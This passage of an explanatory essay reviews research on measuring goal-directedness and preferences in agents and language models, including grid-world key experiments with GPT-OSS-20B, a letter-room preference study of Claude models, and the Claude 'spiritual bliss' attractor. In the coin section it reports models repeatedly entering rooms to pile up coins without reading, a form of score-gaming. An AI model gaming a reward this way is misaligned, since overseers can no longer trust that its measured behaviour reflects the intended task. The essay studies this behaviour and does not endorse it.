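In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts the same 80 per cent, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives the mouse's actual move is −0.50. For random guessing, the average is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always goes the other way, because MacDermott and colleagues let β be negative. The score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and doesn't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or to avoid it.

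It can't separate the corridor from the room either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the target. In the five-place map, suppose an agent always goes from the hallway to corridor K and then to room A. When A is the candidate goal, the agent's choice in the hallway scores log 3, or about 1.10, because one of the three doors leads there. The score is also 1.10 when K is the candidate goal.

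The experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* used a windy grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the agent's score for the true reward function fell, because reaching the goal by accident had become easier. They also had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The score for that function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its moves better than the true reward did. The goal that best predicts where an agent goes can therefore be narrower than the one that produced its policy.

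The score also depends on what the observer measures. Every deterministic agent gets the highest score if the candidate goals can include taking exactly the actions it takes, which is why MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. Two agents with nearly the same policy can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the map.

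### What the record can rule out

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its choice also depends on what it believes will happen there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) determine which actions an observer can rule out. They assume the agent maximises expected utility and knows the true effects of its actions in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's actions, their results and the utility the agent receives, but not its *world model*, its internal picture of what causes what.

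Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. For these patients, the first treatment always works and the second works half the time. Doctors want to use the AI for patients taking another drug, which gives all of them this blood pressure. The record doesn't show how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond if their blood pressure changed. The AI might expect the first treatment to work for all of them or for none, so it could put its overall success rate anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. The range for the second treatment is 20 to 80 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice.

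If 80 per cent of the training patients had this blood pressure, the AI would have to expect a success rate of at least 80 per cent from the first treatment and at most 60 per cent from the second. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose the first. So how often the new conditions occurred in training affects how well the observer can predict the AI, even if the observer already knows its goal.

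Bellot and colleagues prove that records from several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed and not how, no record can rule out any action. The same is true if the observer doesn't see the agent's utility and knows nothing about how it relates to what the designers measure. Partial knowledge of that relationship helps. With the original patients, the AI might expect the first treatment to do up to 40 percentage points worse than the second. If the AI has its own idea of success, which agrees with the designers' at least 90 per cent of the time when a treatment works, the first treatment might be up to 64 points worse by the AI's standard, compared with 100 points if the observer knew nothing about that standard.

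### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. A *language model* is a program trained to predict text, and it can act as an agent by writing its next move. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map and told it to reach a goal square.

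In 100 runs, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent collected the key it needed every time. In 100 other runs, the researchers removed the door, and the agent collected the useless key in only 17 per cent of them. This works much like a devaluation experiment. The agent visited the key far less often when the key didn't help it reach the goal, but an observer who had seen only the first maze might have thought that the agent liked keys.

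The remaining visits are harder to explain. Without the door, 75 per cent of the agent's non-optimal moves went towards the key. However, only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, and a random wrong move would often have brought it closer to the key too. A third maze provides clearer evidence, because it had two equally short routes and a useless key on only one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions.

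Arghal and colleagues also examined how the model represents the grid internally. They used *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The best probes identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the grid decoded by the probes. The researchers conclude that many mistakes come from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

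This is plausible, but some wrong moves would fit a blurred map by chance. The real grid also explained more of the agent's moves overall, about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent for the decoded one. When the researchers edited activations to move the agent or the goal in the model's internal map, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. So they haven't established that the model uses the map the probes found.

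Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed this up in October 2026 with the same model. Over 3,194 decisions on a grid with a key and a door, they used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its situation. They also used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a value g for each state from the model's moves. The *belief-action gap* is

(highest expected g of any action) − (expected g of the action taken)

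where the expectation is over the states the model might believe it is in. A gap of zero means that the model made the best move according to its estimated beliefs and values.

The model's moves were more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values when it could write out its reasoning first. The average gap was 0.268, compared with 0.467 when the researchers made it move immediately. But the probes were worse at locating the agent after the reasoning. They picked the right square in 13.1 per cent of held-out cases, down from 34.8 per cent.

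The gap is only as reliable as the inferred values, which predicted behaviour poorly. They correctly predicted 29.2 per cent of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Guessing among four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two stages, so part of the drop in the gap may come from a better fit.

Some moves don't seem to come from a mistaken belief. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. Its written reasoning influenced its moves more than anything the researchers could edit inside the network. When they gave the model part of the reasoning from a different decision, it put a probability of 60 to 67 per cent on the move from that decision and 13 to 17 per cent on its original move. Steering its activations towards a chosen move worked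 in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as a random edit.

### Four rooms of letters

The grid agents had a goal in their instructions. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) instead let three Anthropic models choose where to go: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while 3.7 Sonnet named AI, creativity and language.

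The researchers then built a virtual hallway with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to answer. One room had letters about the model's stated interests. The other rooms had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The rooms changed places between sessions, and each session began with a tour so the model knew its options. The model could enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway, or wait and think.

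Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In one, there were no coins. In another, the researchers announced after the fourth letter that entering the favourite room now cost 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the room of criticism 2. The model received 200 coins to spend. In the third condition, also after four letters, entering a room earned coins, with 2 for the favourite room, 10 for each of the middle two and 20 for the criticism. This table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room, which would be 25 per cent for a model with no preference:

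| Model | No coins | Entry costs | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had said they liked. Tagliabue and Dung also think that Opus 4's preference survived the costs and rewards. But with ten sessions, the 95 per cent margin of error on its 32.7 per cent is about 13 points, so that figure is compatible with no preference. The shares with coins also include the four letters that each model read before it had information about the coins. These letters made up more than a third of what Opus 4 read in the reward sessions.

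The costs were a weak test of how much the models valued the room. The coins had no other use, so the models gave up nothing of known value by paying, whereas a mink that pushes a heavy door spends effort it could have saved. One payment also let a model read every letter in a room. In the sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with between 128 and 198 of its 200 coins, so it could easily have paid to go in more often. It read more letters in its favourite room when entry cost coins, 6.0 on average compared with 4.6, and the room's share fell only because its reading elsewhere rose even more.

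The first room a model chose is better evidence, because every model made that choice before any mention of coins. The three conditions were identical up to that point, so their sessions can be combined. Opus 4 started in its favourite room in 23 of 30 sessions, Sonnet 4 in 26 and 3.7 Sonnet in 16, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. So 3.7 Sonnet seems to have had some preference too, although it divided its reading almost evenly between the rooms in the sessions without coins. In four of those ten sessions it read exactly two letters in every room, which looks more like working through a list than choosing between topics.

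Counting room visits would have given a completely different result from counting letters read, because a model could earn coins by repeatedly entering a room without reading anything. In the reward sessions, 3.7 Sonnet collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Even at 20 coins per entry, the most any room gave, that takes at least 57 entries, but it read only about 12 letters, half of them in the room of criticism. Sonnet 4 collected about 1,000 coins or more in two sessions, and Opus 4 sometimes did the same on a smaller scale. This behaviour may reflect a preference for coins or a tendency to maximise any score, much as GPT-OSS-20B seemed drawn to a useless key.

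Time spent would have been misleading for other reasons. Opus 4 spent much of its time in the hallway or in a room but not reading, and wrote that it needed to pause and take in what it had read. In one reward session, it stopped in the hallway after writing that it should resist collecting coins. A log of hours per room would have counted these pauses as time spent on wherever it stopped.

Other idle periods may have come from the software. The program showed the models the number of letters only early in a session and kept only their last 100 actions. In more than 95 per cent of test runs, 3.7 Sonnet wrongly decided after five to seven minutes that it had read everything and kept waiting, so Tagliabue and Dung cut its sessions from 20 minutes to ten. Sonnet 4 often made the same mistake and then wrote one philosophical diary entry after another. Because the models thought they had no letters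 left, their waiting doesn't show that they preferred it to reading.

Tagliabue and Dung argue that agreement between what a model says and what it does is evidence that both reflect a real preference. But the two measures aren't fully independent, since training can make a model both say it is interested in consciousness and act that way. The researchers also gave the models a well-being questionnaire, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when the only change was a request to put the answer in a code block. They conclude that the questionnaire doesn't track one stable state and are unsure whether either experiment measures welfare.

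Newer models may be harder to study this way. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 responds to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. If so, its stated preferences are a poor check on what its behaviour reveals.

### Conversations that end in the same place

A model can also tend to visit certain states in conversation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, calls one of these the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. When two copies of the model talked to each other without a set task, they drifted towards expressions of gratitude, spiritual language and emojis. According to *Claude 4*, an online guide to the models, this happened in 90 to 100 per cent of open-ended conversations. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* quotes an example in which the copies end up exchanging little more than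 "Perfect stillness" and "Silence".

An *attractor* is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and then stay near. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom, although it has no preferences. The interviewer in *Claude Finds God*, a conversation with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, describes the two copies of Claude as converging in a kind of feedback loop. Each copy responds to the other's last message, so if both tend to answer warmth with slightly more warmth, the conversation becomes more effusive even if neither is aiming for that.

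The high frequency doesn't require a strong pull at any one moment. Suppose an ordinary conversation has a 5 per cent chance of turning spiritual at each message, and a spiritual one has a 0.5 per cent chance of turning back. In the long run, 91 per cent of messages will be spiritual, even though an ordinary conversation has a 95 per cent chance of staying ordinary at the next message. Similarly, an aimless agent rarely entered the room with the sticking door but spent most of its time there.

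Unlike a door that sticks, which is part of the dynamics, the copies write every message themselves, so the drift comes from their policies. They could be pursuing the state, acting out something like a habit, or imitating how such conversations go in their training text. Tagliabue and Dung's definition of a *conversational attractor* doesn't separate these explanations. A topic qualifies if a model consistently states an interest in it or keeps returning to it, so frequency alone is enough.

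Later models seem to behave differently. *Model Welfare Assessment*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour compared with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. So the tendency can change between models, but this doesn't show whether it was a preference or a habit, because training could change either just as easily.

A better test would change what the copies can do. If they are pursuing the state, they should return to it after an interruption and take a more direct route if offered one. If they are only drifting, a change of subject should lead the conversation elsewhere until the drift starts again. It would also help to let the copies end the conversation. Tagliabue and Dung mention that Anthropic has let Claude Opus 4 end abusive conversations. If a copy knew it could leave at any point, staying would at least be a choice, which it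 isn't for a model that has to answer every message.
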